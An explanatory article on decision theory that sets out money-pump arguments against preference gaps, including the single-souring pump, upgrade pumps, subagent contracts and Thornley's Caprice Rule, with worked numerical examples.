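# Single-Souring and Related Money Pumps Against Preference Gaps

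## Preference gaps, sourings and what counts as a money pump

In decision theory, a money pump is a sequence of choices in which an agent who knows every offer in advance gives up something it could have kept for free, and gets nothing in return. Philosophers and economists use money pumps to test preferences. If preferences with a certain structure lead an agent into a pump, that counts against having them. The oldest money pumps target preference cycles. A later family, of which the single-souring pump is the simplest, targets preference gaps. An agent has a preference gap between two options when it prefers neither to the other and is not indifferent between them.

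Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, retells the first example of a money pump, which Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes published in 1955. A candidate prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, the associate post to an assistant professorship at $6,000, and the assistant post to the full one. In Gustafsson's telling, a dean offers to swap each contract for the one the candidate prefers to it, for $20 a swap. After three swaps the candidate holds the original contract and is $60 poorer. The loss can be in anything the agent cares about, not only money. Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, apply the same standard to agents who avoid or seek bets with unknown odds, and argue that these agents too will give up, for no gain, something they could have kept for free.

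Completeness rules out preference gaps by requiring that, for any two options, an agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. It is one of four axioms that together yield expected utility theory, on which an agent ranks options by their probability-weighted utility. Gustafsson defends all four, three of them with money pumps in the strict sense. His arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness, so they lose a premise if the case against gaps fails.

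### Weak preference, strict preference, indifference and gaps

Write X ≿ Y for "the agent holds X at least as preferred as Y". The other relations come from this one by definition:

- X ≻ Y (strict preference): X ≿ Y, and not Y ≿ X.
- X ∼ Y (indifference): X ≿ Y and Y ≿ X.
- X ∥ Y (preference gap): neither X ≿ Y nor Y ≿ X.

Indifference and preference gaps are easy to confuse because both are symmetrical and neither involves a strict preference. An agent that must choose between the two options will take one in either case, so a single choice does not reveal which relation holds. The difference appears when one option changes slightly. A souring of X, written X−, is certainly worse than X in one respect the agent cares about and otherwise the same. A sweetening, X+, is certainly better in one such respect and otherwise the same.

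Suppose an agent can choose between two pots, each containing ten dollar bills, and has no strict preference between them. If a bill is removed from the first pot, the agent prefers the second, and if a bill is added to the first pot instead, the agent prefers the first. Indifference ordinarily works this way, with any souring or sweetening, however small, creating a strict preference. Now suppose the options are a Fabergé egg and the agent's long-lost wedding album, and the agent again has no strict preference between them. The agent prefers the egg with a dollar bill to the egg alone, but may still have no strict preference between the egg with the dollar and the album.

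Francis and Gustafsson (2025) note in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* that Joseph Raz called this insensitivity the "mark of incommensurability". Their own example is a choice between becoming a lawyer, which pays better, and becoming a poet, which is more fulfilling. Someone with no precise way of trading pay against fulfilment has a reason for each career but no decisive reason for either. An extra dollar of salary slightly strengthens the case for law, but the two careers may remain just as hard to compare.

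### What small changes establish

Inferring a preference gap from the fact that a small change did not settle the agent's preference requires a premise about transitivity. In *Small amendment arguments*, van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2024) work out exactly which premise. They take two options x and y between which the agent has no strict preference, and a third option that differs only slightly from x. The change may be an improvement, a deterioration, or a neutral variation that leaves the agent indifferent, and each kind requires its own condition to conclude that there is a gap between x and y (x ∥ y).

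| Small change to x | What the agent's preferences show | Condition needed to infer x ∥ y |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement, x+ | x+ ≻ x, but not x+ ≻ y | If x+ ≻ x and x ∼ y, then x+ ≻ y |
| Deterioration, x− | x ≻ x−, but not y ≻ x− | If y ∼ x and x ≻ x−, then y ≻ x− |
| Neutral variant, x′ | x′ ∼ x, but x′ ≻ y or y ≻ x′ | If x′ ∼ x and x ∼ y, then x′ ∼ y |

The egg with the dollar is an improvement on the egg alone. If the agent were indifferent between egg and album, the condition in the first row would make it prefer the egg with the dollar to the album. It doesn't, so it is not indifferent. For the neutral variant, van Hees and colleagues imagine a music lover who is indifferent between Bob Dylan's first and second Amsterdam concerts of 2009. The music lover prefers the second concert to a 1966 Bayreuth performance of *Tristan und Isolde*, but has no strict preference between the first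 concert and the opera.

Assuming Suzumura consistency instead is enough to show the weaker conclusion that there is a gap somewhere among the three options, but not where it is. Preferences are Suzumura consistent if no chain of weak preferences runs from x to y when the agent strictly prefers y to x.

An observer who is not entitled to these premises cannot infer a gap. Suppose an agent is indifferent between the egg and the album, and between the egg with the dollar and the album, but prefers the egg with the dollar to the egg alone. It chooses as the agent with a gap might. Its preferences are complete and contain no cycle of strict preference, though they violate transitivity. *The argument from small improvement is a red herring* (2023) makes the related objection that the small-improvement argument gives no reason to abandon completeness unless one has an independent reason to favour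 transitivity over it.

This matters less for money pumps than one might expect, because insensitivity to souring exposes the agent whether one calls the underlying relation a gap or a stubborn kind of indifference. Later in *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson discusses an agent that is indifferent between a free trip to Austin and a free trip to Boston, and also between the free Austin trip and a Boston trip that costs $1, although it prefers the free Boston trip to the one that costs $1. This indifference is as insensitive to souring as a gap would be. Gustafsson replies that a variant of the precaution pump, the pump on which the argument for completeness relies, also works against this agent.

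Van Hees and colleagues take Suzumura consistency, which excludes every cycle that contains a strict preference, to exclude money pumps as well. They conclude that if it is sufficient for rational choice, small amendments may be a problem only for agents whose preferences are complete. Suzumura consistency does seem to exclude pumps that run round a cycle. But an agent with A ≻ A−, A ∥ B and B ∥ A− is also Suzumura consistent, because no chain of weak preferences leads from A− back to A. If that agent feels free to take either side of a gap, it could still swap A for B and then B for A−.

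### Gaps that make a practical difference

Could there be a gap so fragile that any souring of either option would break it? Perhaps, but Gustafsson argues that it would make no practical difference. Start with an agent whose preferences conform to expected utility theory, and replace every indifference between its options with a gap. The strict preferences stay exactly as they were. If the agent rejects an option only when it strictly prefers another, it will reject the same options as before, in every choice it could face. It now violates completeness and is no easier to exploit than it was. Gustafsson therefore treats such fragile gaps as cases of indifference and builds some resistance to souring into what a gap is:

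**Weak Insensitivity to Souring.** If X ∥ Y, then either there is a souring X− such that X ≻ X− and X− ∥ Y, or there is a souring Y− such that Y ≻ Y− and Y− ∥ X.

This is a stipulation about which gaps are under discussion. It guarantees resistance on one side only, and Gustafsson adds a substantive requirement of rationality to cover the other:

**Symmetry of Souring Sensitivity.** If X ∥ Y and there is a souring X− such that X ≻ X− and X− ∥ Y, then there is a souring Y− such that Y ≻ Y− and Y− ∥ X.

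The idea is that a gap reflects some perplexity about how the options compare, and if the gap remains when one option is made slightly worse, it should also remain when the other is. One objection is that some prospects may have no sourings. For example, a person may be unable to compare existing with never having existed, and it is hard to see what a slightly worse version of never existing would be. Gustafsson replies by restricting the principle to prospects whose outcomes could figure in some decision the agent might face.

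Together the two principles give a stronger one:

**Strong Insensitivity to Souring.** If X ∥ Y, then there is a souring X− such that X ≻ X− and X− ∥ Y.

Given X ∥ Y, the weak principle implies that X or Y has a suitable souring. If Y has one, symmetry with X and Y exchanged implies that X does too, so X has one in either case. The result can be applied repeatedly. Once A− ∥ B holds, there is a further souring A−− with A− ≻ A−− and A−− ∥ B.

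A pump that sours only one option needs only the weak principle, since we can let A be whichever option can be soured without closing the gap. A pump that sours both options also needs symmetry, so someone who doubts symmetry can resist it.

### A numerical example

We can represent each option in the choice between law and poetry as a pair of numbers, with fulfilment first and pay second. The agent is unsure whether to weight fulfilment at 0.4 and pay at 0.6, or fulfilment at 0.6 and pay at 0.4. It weakly prefers X to Y when X scores at least as high as Y on both weightings. In every strict preference below, the favoured option scores higher on both.

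| Option | (fulfilment, pay) | Score at 0.4/0.6 | Score at 0.6/0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A+ | (0, 11) | 6.6 | 4.4 |
| A | (0, 10) | 6 | 4 |
| A− | (0, 9) | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| A−− | (0, 8) | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| B | (10, 0) | 4 | 6 |
| B− | (9, 0) | 3.6 | 5.4 |

A is the legal career and B is the poetic one. A− is the legal career with a pay cut, A−− is the same career with a further cut, and A+ is the same career with a pay rise. B− is a slightly less fulfilling life of poetry. The comparisons are as follows:

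| Pair | At 0.4/0.6 | At 0.6/0.4 | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A+ and A | 6.6 > 6 | 4.4 > 4 | A+ ≻ A |
| A and A− | 6 > 5.4 | 4 > 3.6 | A ≻ A− |
| A− and A−− | 5.4 > 4.8 | 3.6 > 3.2 | A− ≻ A−− |
| B and B− | 4 > 3.6 | 6 > 5.4 | B ≻ B− |
| A+ and B | 6.6 > 4 | 4.4 < 6 | A+ ∥ B |
| A and B | 6 > 4 | 4 < 6 | A ∥ B |
| A− and B | 5.4 > 4 | 3.6 < 6 | A− ∥ B |
| A−− and B | 4.8 > 4 | 3.2 < 6 | A−− ∥ B |
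| A+ and B− | 6.6 > 3.6 | 4.4 < 5.4 | A+ ∥ B− |
| A and B− | 6 > 3.6 | 4 < 5.4 | A ∥ B− |
| A− and B− | 5.4 > 3.6 | 3.6 < 5.4 | A− ∥ B− |
| A−− and B− | 4.8 > 3.6 | 3.2 < 5.4 | A−− ∥ B− |

The three remaining pairs (A+ and A−, A+ and A−−, A and A−−) follow by transitivity, which these preferences satisfy.

The gap is insensitive to a small pay cut because A leads B by two points on the first weighting and trails by two on the second, and the cut shrinks the lead without eliminating it. Law at a pay of 7 scores 4.2 and 2.8, which still leaves a gap with B, but at a pay of 6 it scores 3.6 and 2.4, and the agent prefers poetry. An agent with one fixed weighting of 0.5/0.5 gives A and B 5 points each and is indifferent between them, so the first pay cut, which lowers A's score to 4.5, makes it prefer B.

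### Choosing, now and later

What may the agent choose when it has gaps? Van Hees and colleagues distinguish an optimal option, which the agent holds at least as preferred as every alternative, from a maximal one, to which it strictly prefers no alternative. Between A and B nothing is optimal and both are maximal. An agent that insisted on optimal options would be stuck, so the usual standard for agents with gaps is the maximality rule: an option may be chosen if no available option is strictly preferred to it. (Gustafsson thinks that in a gap it is more accurate to call neither option irrational than to call both permitted, but the pumps need only the former.)

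Under the maximality rule, whether the agent may take the soured option A− depends on whether A is still available. If A, A− and B are all available, the rule excludes A−, because the agent prefers A. If only A− and B are available, it allows A−. The pumps depend on this feature, because an exploiter who controls the order of the offers can make sure A is gone before the agent chooses between A− and B.

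A decision tree represents such an order. It consists of choice nodes, each with branches leading to another node or to a final result. A plan specifies what to choose at every choice node the agent could reach while following it. In the trees that Gustafsson uses, the agent knows the whole tree from the start and its preferences never change. The first condition is needed because an agent can lose to someone better informed without being irrational. The second ensures that the original preferences are the ones being tested, because if the agent has to give them up to escape the pump, the argument against them has succeeded.

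An agent can move through a decision tree in several ways. A myopic agent treats each choice as if it were the only one it would make. A sophisticated agent uses backward induction, predicting what it would choose at later nodes and treating those predicted choices as the results of its present options. A resolute agent adopts a plan at the outset and follows it, even where it might have chosen differently at a later node without the plan.

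The professorship example shows how much this matters. Call the full, associate and assistant posts P, Q and R, with P ≻ Q ≻ R ≻ P, and let P− be the full post with a loss of money small enough that P− ≻ Q and R ≻ P−. The candidate starts with P and is offered R in exchange. Anyone who accepts can then exchange R for Q, and after that Q for P−. The myopic candidate accepts every offer and ends with P−. The sophisticated candidate reasons backward from the last offer. They would exchange Q for P−, so accepting the second offer would lead to P−, and they prefer to keep R. Accepting the first offer therefore leads to R, which they prefer to P. They make only that one swap and have not paid for anything they could have kept for free.

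Backward induction of this kind relies on separability, the premise that what is rational at a point in a tree depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point. So when an agent with preference gaps reaches a node where only A− and B remain, having turned down A earlier doesn't affect which choices are rational there. Some defenders of resolute choice reject separability, while Gustafsson defends it at length.

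### Forcing and non-forcing pumps

Pumped agents violate a rule that Gustafsson calls the Principle of Unexploitability. Suppose that an agent knows what decision problem it faces and that two plans are available to it. One plan ends in X and is the only plan that amounts to turning down all of an exploiter's offers. The other ends in X−, a souring of X, with X ≻ X−. According to the principle, a rational agent does not follow the plan that ends in X−.

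Without the clause about walking away, an agent would count as irrational merely for ending with X− when some other route led to X. Gustafsson thinks this test is too broad, because in some infinite series of trades it would count agents as irrational even though their preferences are clearly in order. The clause limits the charge to losses the agent could have avoided by declining to deal. It also means that an exploiter who might have to hand over something of real value, with no assurance of profit, does not have a proper money pump.

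A second principle, which Gustafsson calls Preferential Invulnerability, links irrational choices to irrational preferences. Under this principle, if a set of preferences forces an agent to violate a requirement of rationality in some possible situation, those preferences are irrational in every situation, however unlikely anyone is to meet the exploiter. But the preferences must *force* the violation, and money pumps differ in whether the preferences do so.

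In a forcing pump, rationality requires every step towards the loss. In a non-forcing pump, no step is irrational but at least one is not required, so the agent can rationally avoid the loss. Agents with cyclic preferences are vulnerable to a forcing pump, which Gustafsson and Rabinowicz devised by putting the bad offer first. This pump relies on the same foresight that protected the candidate in the earlier sequence. The candidate holds P and can first exchange it for P−. If it refuses, it can exchange P for Q, and if it refuses that too, P for R. At the last node it would take R, since R ≻ P. At the second node it would therefore be choosing between Q and R, and would take Q, since Q ≻ R. At the first node it is therefore choosing between P− and Q, and takes P−, since P− ≻ Q.

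Each step there rests on a strict preference. With a gap, the agent has no strict preference at the point where one would help the exploiter. At a node offering A− and B, the maximality rule allows either, so the exploiter cannot count on the agent taking A−, and the agent, looking ahead, cannot tell from its preferences alone which it would take. Turning this into a forcing pump requires a further principle about how to act when a later choice is open in this way. Francis and Gustafsson acknowledge that money pumps against incomplete preferences need more assumptions than the best ones against cycles.

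## The single-souring pump

The single-souring pump consists of two offers. The agent begins with A. At node 1 it can keep A, which ends the sequence, or trade it for B. If it trades, it reaches node 2, where it can keep B or trade it for A−, a slightly worse version of A. The agent knows about both offers before it answers the first.

In the numerical example, A is the legal career with pay of 10, B is the poetic career, and A− is the legal career with pay of 9. The agent trades law for poetry, then poetry for law at lower pay. The table shows the agent's scores before and after each trade under the two weightings of fulfilment and pay.

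| Trade | Score at 0.4/0.6 | Score at 0.6/0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| A for B | 6 to 4 (−2) | 4 to 6 (+2) |
| B for A− | 4 to 5.4 (+1.4) | 6 to 3.6 (−2.4) |
| Both trades, A for A− | 6 to 5.4 (−0.6) | 4 to 3.6 (−0.4) |

A trade goes against this agent's preferences if it lowers the score on both weightings. The first trade lowers the score on one weighting and raises it on the other, and the second does the reverse. Together they lower the score on both, leaving the agent in its original career with less pay.

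The agent with a fixed 0.5/0.5 weighting would be safe. It may accept the first trade, but it would refuse the second because it prefers B to A−.

### From cold tea to a decision tree

The example goes back to Chang's *Introduction* to a 1997 collection on incommensurability and practical reason. Someone about to drink a hot, freshly brewed cup of tea accepts an offer to swap it for coffee, then accepts another to swap the coffee for tea that is less hot and less fresh. The drinker can't compare either tea with the coffee for taste, but definitely finds the first tea tastier than the second.

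Chang was arguing against philosophers who think a choice between incomparable options can be justified. If they are right, each swap may be justified even though the drinker ends up with a worse drink than they started with. Chang challenged these philosophers to explain, without an ad hoc rule, how practical reason keeps people from becoming "merit pumps", and added that repeating the pattern across many options and values would leave people with lives barely worth living.

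In the numerical example, repeated swaps can leave the agent much worse off. Suppose it swaps law at a pay of 10 for poetry at a fulfilment of 10, then poetry for law at 9, law for poetry at 9, poetry for law at 8, and so on. The two weightings disagree about a swap as long as the smaller figure is more than two-thirds of the larger. The agent can therefore go all the way down to law at a pay of 3 without ever trading against a preference. It can then swap that for poetry at a fulfilment of 3, and first has to refuse when it is offered law at a pay of 2. With smaller steps, it could go even lower.

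Chang doubts that any options are incomparable, and thinks that two options can instead be "on a par", a fourth way of comparing besides better, worse and equally good. Peterson, in *Parity, Clumpiness and Rational Choice* (2007), used the money pump to argue against parity and against the related idea that such options belong to the same "clump" of value. The central premise is that value guides choice, in the sense that an agent may not choose the less valuable of two objects but may choose either if they are equally valuable, on a par or in the same clump. On this premise, it seems that the agent may swap A for B and then B for A−.

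Gustafsson objects that Peterson's argument implicitly assumes a myopic agent. The premise covers a choice between A and B, whereas at node 1 the agent chooses between A and a further choice, in which it might take A−. A myopic agent ignores this difference, but for an agent with foresight, permission to choose B over A doesn't settle whether it may make the first trade.

The philosopher John Broome discussed the same pattern of choices in several works. Gustafsson cites two of them, from 1999 and 2000, for the principle that the sequence ending in A− violates a requirement of rationality. A later version, in Broome's *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, uses Jean-Paul Sartre's student in wartime France, who must either stay with his mother or try to reach Britain and join the Free French. On the first day the student could travel by a reasonably safe route, but he chooses to stay. By the next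 day that route has closed, and he chooses a more dangerous route over staying. He never chooses the worse of the two available options, but he ends up with a dangerous journey when he could have had a safer one.

Here the safer journey is A, staying is B and the dangerous journey is A−. The student doesn't start out with A, and nobody profits from his choices. The story would also work if he didn't know on the first day that he would have to choose again, but then his loss might show only that he lacked information.

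Gustafsson's version removes these complications. The agent knows the whole decision tree, and it gets A if it refuses every offer. The principle that Gustafsson attributes to Broome is broader, since it rules out the sequence that ends in A− even if refusing every offer would have left the agent with B.

### Six premises

The argument that an agent with a preference gap may end up with A− uses the following premises:

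- **The gap.** A ∥ B, so taking B in place of A does not go against a preference.
- **One souring that leaves the gap open.** A ≻ A− and A− ∥ B. Because of the strict preference, ending with A− is a real loss. Because of the gap, the agent has no preference that tells it to refuse the second trade.
- **Knowledge of the tree.** The agent knows both offers in advance.
- **The maximality rule.** At node 2 the rule allows the agent to take A−, since A is no longer available.
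- **Separability.** At node 2 only B and A− remain, so the fact that the agent turned down A makes neither choice irrational.
- **Unexploitability.** The agent could have kept A by declining both offers, so a plan that ends in A− violates a requirement of rationality.

None of these is an axiom of expected utility theory. In particular, the pump doesn't require transitivity.

The maximality rule is easy to apply at node 2, where each option has a single result. It is harder to apply at node 1 because the agent's preferences leave the later choice open, so the agent cannot replace that choice with one result and compare the result with A. Gustafsson ultimately argues that the first trade is irrational, but also considers a cautious case for it. Trading may seem not to be irrational, since one possible result is B, which the agent doesn't disprefer to A. If this reasoning were right, the agent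 could make both trades without an irrational step.

The argument also depends on separability at node 2. Someone who thinks a rejected option should still count can say that the agent must now refuse A− because it turned down A. Thornley's past-options policy requires this refusal, since it forbids choosing anything strictly worse than an option one has previously turned down.

The second premise requires only one souring, whichever option has it, so Weak Insensitivity to Souring is enough. If only the poetic career had such a souring, the exploiter would need an agent that starts with poetry, and the tree would be the same with the labels exchanged. The agent would trade poetry for law, and then law for a slightly less fulfilling life of poetry.

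Denying Symmetry of Souring Sensitivity therefore doesn't defeat this pump, but it limits where the exploiter can begin. Suppose the agent starts with law and would prefer poetry if law paid any less. It might accept the first trade but would refuse the second.

### The odds of a loss

The maximality rule allows either choice across a gap and assigns no probabilities, so calculating the odds requires an assumption about how the agent chooses. If it tosses a fair coin at each node, it keeps A with probability 1/2. Otherwise it tosses again at node 2, so its overall probabilities of ending with B and A− are 1/4 each.

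A loss soon becomes likely over repeated runs. If the agent starts each run with a fresh A and the tosses are independent, the probability of at least one loss in ten runs is 1 − (3/4)¹⁰, or about 94%, and the expected number of losses is 2.5.

These figures depend on how likely the agent is to trade at each gap, as well as on its preferences. If it trades with probability p at each gap, it loses in a given run with probability p². An agent that trades one time in ten loses in one run out of a hundred, and has about a 10% chance of at least one loss in ten runs. Agents with exactly the same preferences can lose in every run, if they always trade at gaps, or in none, if they never do.

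The pump is also a poor way to make money. As Gustafsson points out, the agent may refuse the second trade, and then the exploiter has only traded B for A. That may be a bad deal for the exploiter, and it isn't a loss for the agent, because the agent doesn't prefer A to B.

Suppose the exploiter gains g when the agent ends up with A− instead of A, and loses c by giving up B for A. Against the coin-tossing agent, the exploiter gains g in a quarter of runs, loses c in another quarter and breaks even in the rest. The average profit is (g − c)/4 per run, which is positive only if g is greater than c. But g is the value of a souring small enough to leave the gap open, while c is the difference in value between two quite different goods. An exploiter who values A at least as much as B loses nothing by swapping B for A, but the agent's preferences don't guarantee that the exploiter values them this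 way.

### What a non-forcing pump can establish

The single-souring pump is non-forcing if neither trade is irrational. Gustafsson distinguishes this from the stronger claim that rationality permits both trades, which would make the pump permitting.

The distinction matters because of how Gustafsson understands choice across a preference gap. If an agent is indifferent between two options, rationality permits it to choose either. If it has a gap between them, Gustafsson thinks that rationality permits neither choice, yet neither is irrational. This follows from a definition on which an act is irrational only if rationality permits not doing it but does not permit doing it. In a choice between B and A−, not choosing A− means choosing B, so if rationality doesn't permit choosing B either, choosing A− isn't irrational.

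On Peterson's premise, by contrast, the agent may positively choose either of two options on a par. The agent can lose on either view, because its preferences give it no decisive reason to refuse A− at node 2.

Neither view makes the pump forcing, which limits what the pump can establish about preferences. Preferential Invulnerability rules out only preferences that force a violation, and here the agent can keep its gaps and still end up with A or B. The pump does show that the maximality rule, applied afresh at each node, cannot guarantee that the agent avoids a loss it foresaw. An agent that wants this guarantee needs an additional rule or different preferences.

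Philosophers also disagree about whether an agent that ends up with A− has done anything wrong. Broome said in 2001 that the student does nothing wrong. On this view, the student's only protection is that intentions tend to persist, so once he has decided to stay with his mother, he will probably do so. Broome later added that it is irrational to drop an intention without thinking about it, but this is weak protection because the student can reconsider and then rationally take the dangerous route.

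*Seeming Incomparability and Rational Choice* uses two cases to reach a similar verdict. In the first, an agent has turned down A+ for B and can now keep B or swap it for A. Keeping B seems more rational, because swapping would leave the agent with something worse than A+. In the second, the agent has turned down B+ for A and can now keep A or swap it for B. Here keeping A seems more rational. But the second choice is between A and B in both cases. If the rationality of choosing one over the other depends only on how they compare, choosing B cannot be more rational than choosing A in the first case and less rational in the second.

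The paper concludes that an agent that pumps itself in this way is no less rational than one that doesn't. The first choice can't make one less rational than the other, because in each case the agent that swaps and the agent that stays have made the same first choice. Allowing past options to matter would distinguish them, but the paper rejects this as a form of the sunk-cost fallacy, so its argument is only as strong as its version of separability.

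Others think the agent does go wrong. In a 2012 paper that Gustafsson discusses, Rabinowicz models an agent with a gap as undecided between two complete rankings, B ≻ A ≻ A− and A ≻ A− ≻ B. The two weightings in the numerical example give these rankings. Rabinowicz holds that neither trade is irrational on its own, since each agrees with one ranking, but that the pair is irrational, since both rankings place A above A−. Gustafsson denies that a sequence can be irrational when the agent's preferences, beliefs and individual choices are all rational.

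Broome now also thinks that the student goes wrong, but for a different reason. On his newer view, it is vague whether staying or leaving is better, and there is no definite gap in value between them. Each way of making "better" precise ranks the two. Of the two weightings, 0.4/0.6 makes the first trade a mistake and 0.6/0.4 makes the second one a mistake. An agent that makes both trades has definitely made a mistake, though there is usually no answer to which trade it was.

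Only someone who replaces the gap with vagueness can give this explanation. Gustafsson (2016), in *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*, found that a parallel distinction determines whether the money pump for transitivity works. The pump fails if rational preferences may be incomplete, but it works if they must be complete but may be indeterminate.

An agent whose gaps are genuine can still add a rule for choosing across them. Gustafsson acknowledges that a requirement that doesn't conflict with the agent's preferences may block a non-forcing pump, though further assumptions about how the agent chooses can sometimes make the agent vulnerable again. The simplest such rule is to keep what one has unless one strictly prefers the alternative. An agent that follows this rule declines the first trade and keeps A, but an exploiter who knows the rule can design the offers around it.

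## Upgrade pumps, which catch agents that keep what they have

*Why Subagents?* (Wentworth 2019) describes an agent that trades only for something it strictly prefers to what it has. The agent prefers pizza with both pepperoni and mushrooms to pizza with either topping alone, and prefers pizza with either topping to plain cheese. It won't trade a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one or the reverse, whereas an indifferent agent would swap them back and forth as long as swapping cost nothing.

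Wentworth compares the agent to a committee that must agree unanimously to any trade. One member wants pepperoni whether or not there are mushrooms, and the other wants mushrooms whether or not there is pepperoni. A committee can represent any preferences over a finite set of options as long as they contain no cycles. Each member scores the options on its own scale, and the agent prefers X to Y exactly when every member scores X higher. In the choice between law and poetry, the two weightings of fulfilment and pay can be the members. The agent keeps what it has whenever a member vetoes a trade that would lower that member's score.

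The veto rule blocks the first trade of the single-souring pump. It also prevents any series of trades from taking the agent from A to A−, because every trade that gets past both vetoes leaves the agent at least as well off on both weightings. Wentworth concluded that the committee is not exploitable and does not throw away resources.

### The single-sweetening tree

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) agrees that the veto rule blocks the single-souring pump, but points out that the rule fails when the second offer is an improvement on A. The agent starts with A again. At node 1 it can keep A or trade it for B. If it trades, it reaches node 2, where it can keep B or trade it for A+. An agent that follows the rule refuses B and ends with A when it could have had A+.

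In the numerical example, A+ is the legal career with pay of 11 instead of 10.

| Trade | Score at 0.4/0.6 | Score at 0.6/0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| A for B | 6 to 4 (−2) | 4 to 6 (+2) |
| B for A+ | 4 to 6.6 (+2.6) | 6 to 4.4 (−1.6) |
| Both trades, A for A+ | 6 to 6.6 (+0.6) | 4 to 4.4 (+0.4) |

The agent turns down the first trade because it is a loss on the weighting that favours pay, although making both trades would be a larger gain on that weighting than on the other. An agent that instead accepts every trade that doesn't go against its preferences gets A+ in this tree but ends with A− in the single-souring tree, so neither habit is safe in both trees.

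An agent that looks ahead and follows the maximality rule can avoid the upgrade pump. At node 1 it sees that its possible plans lead to A, B or A+. It strictly prefers A+ to A, so the rule excludes keeping A. It doesn't strictly prefer any of these outcomes to B or A+, so it can trade and then choose either. At node 2 it doesn't need to remember that it once had A, because both remaining options were acceptable from the start. In the single-souring tree, an agent that trades must also stick to its plan or take account of what it turned down.

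Foresight doesn't help an agent that still follows the veto rule at each node. The agent predicts that it would keep B at node 2, so at node 1 it sees a choice between A and B, and keeps A.

An agent that predicts its second choice without planning it may also keep A. Suppose it expects to take A+ with probability q and B otherwise, and compares gambles by their expected score on each weighting. Trading at node 1 then scores 4 + 2.6q on the first weighting and 6 − 1.6q on the second. This is always above A's score of 4 on the second weighting, but it is above A's score of 6 on the first only if q is greater than 10/13, about 77%. At any lower probability there is a gap between trading and keeping A, and the maximality rule allows either.

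### Whether a missed gain counts

The veto agent does not violate Gustafsson's Principle of Unexploitability here, because it refuses every offer, keeps A and pays nothing, so nobody profits. Thornley uses a broader standard, on which an agent should not pursue a dominated strategy. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy leads to something the agent strictly prefers. An agent violates this standard if it ends with A when A+ was available, or with A− when A was available.

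The broader test has some appeal, because an agent that settles for a pay of 10 when it could have had 11 has done worse than it knew it could, just like one that settles for 9 when it could have had 10. It seems arbitrary to fault an agent only if the better option is the one it started with. But an exploiter can do more damage with the single-souring pump, since an agent caught by it repeatedly can lose most of its pay. In the single-sweetening tree, an agent that keeps refusing keeps its current pay, and whoever offers the tree has to supply the pay rise.

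A middleman can still profit from an agent that follows the veto rule. Suppose the middleman offers the agent law at a pay of 10.5 in exchange for law at 10. The agent accepts because the trade is better on both weightings. The middleman then trades law at 10 for poetry and poetry for law at 11, and keeps the difference of 0.5. The agent could have made those two trades itself, so it has paid for an upgrade it could have had for free. This isn't a money pump in Gustafsson's sense, because the agent is still better off than if it had refused to deal.

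### Contracts between subagents

Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, withdraw the claim that the veto rule wastes nothing. They argue that the members of a committee with this rule have a reason to sign contracts limiting their own vetoes, and that these contracts remove the preference gaps. Wentworth and Lorell were interested in the question partly because of Thornley's proposal to use preference gaps in designing AI systems that people can shut down.

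Their example has two people, David and John, who share a pizza. They get several chances to swap it for another, randomly chosen pizza, and either of them can veto a swap. Their utilities are as follows:

| Person | Sausage | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Mushroom | Cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| David | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about how anchovy compares with each. Mushroom, anchovy and pepperoni therefore correspond to A, B and A+. John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can't get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy.

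Under the simplest contract, each person gives up the veto that blocks the other. The pair then ranks sausage first, followed by pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese. But this may be a bad deal for one of them if one kind of offer is more common. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by having the contract decide at random whether each person gives up their veto, with probabilities that leave the expected amount of anchovy unchanged.

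Suppose that David and John are equally likely to start with mushroom or anchovy and will get at most one offer. If they have mushroom, there is a 20% chance that someone offers them anchovy. If they have anchovy, there is a 60% chance that someone offers them pepperoni. The table shows the probability of ending with each pizza and the expected utilities.

| Contract | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | David | John |
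|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Both give up their vetoes | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| John gives up his; David gives up his with probability 1/3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 1.6 |

David loses from the simple contract because it lowers the probability of anchovy too much. The randomised contract keeps that probability at 0.5 and shifts a probability of 0.1 from mushroom to pepperoni, so both gain.

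Wentworth and Lorell extend this to any agent that prefers one option to another and has a gap between each of them and some third option. They call such preferences strongly incomplete. Gaps that survive a small souring or sweetening always have this structure. They argue that in these cases a random contract can move probability from the less preferred of the first two options to the more preferred one without changing the probability of the third.

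If no three options fit the pattern, a utility function can represent the agent's preferences. We can group options that have gaps between them. Every option in one group then compares the same way with every option in another, so the groups form a single ranking and we can number them from worst to best. The remaining gaps are the fragile kind that Gustafsson treats as indifference.

Strongly incomplete preferences give the agent a reason to change them, so Wentworth and Lorell conclude that "non-dominated strategy implies utility maximization". However, the utility function they construct only ranks a finite list of options. It does not provide a rule for weighing gambles, which expected utility theory also requires.

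They also acknowledge that it is odd for their subagents to ignore the future when they trade but consider it when they sign contracts. They suggest that this could describe a shortsighted agent whose preferences a designer or evolution has shaped in advance. Subagents with different beliefs about future offers also may not find probabilities that suit them both, although they might be able to bet with each other instead.

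### Thornley's reply

In a comment on Wentworth and Lorell's essay, Thornley objected that they had tested only a "myopic veto rule". An agent with preference gaps could instead follow what Thornley calls the Caprice Rule. The rule forbids a sequence of trades if another available sequence leads to a result that is at least as good on all of the agent's utility functions and better on at least one. The agent chooses arbitrarily among the remaining sequences.

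This rule covers both trees. In the single-souring tree, it prevents the agent from ending with A− after turning down A, just as the past-options policy does. In the pizza example, an agent that knows pepperoni will be available after anchovy makes at least the first swap. It never ends up with mushroom, so there is no probability of mushroom for a contract to shift to pepperoni. The agent's preferences are still incomplete. It always chooses A+ over A, but it may choose either option when given only A and B, or only A+ and B.

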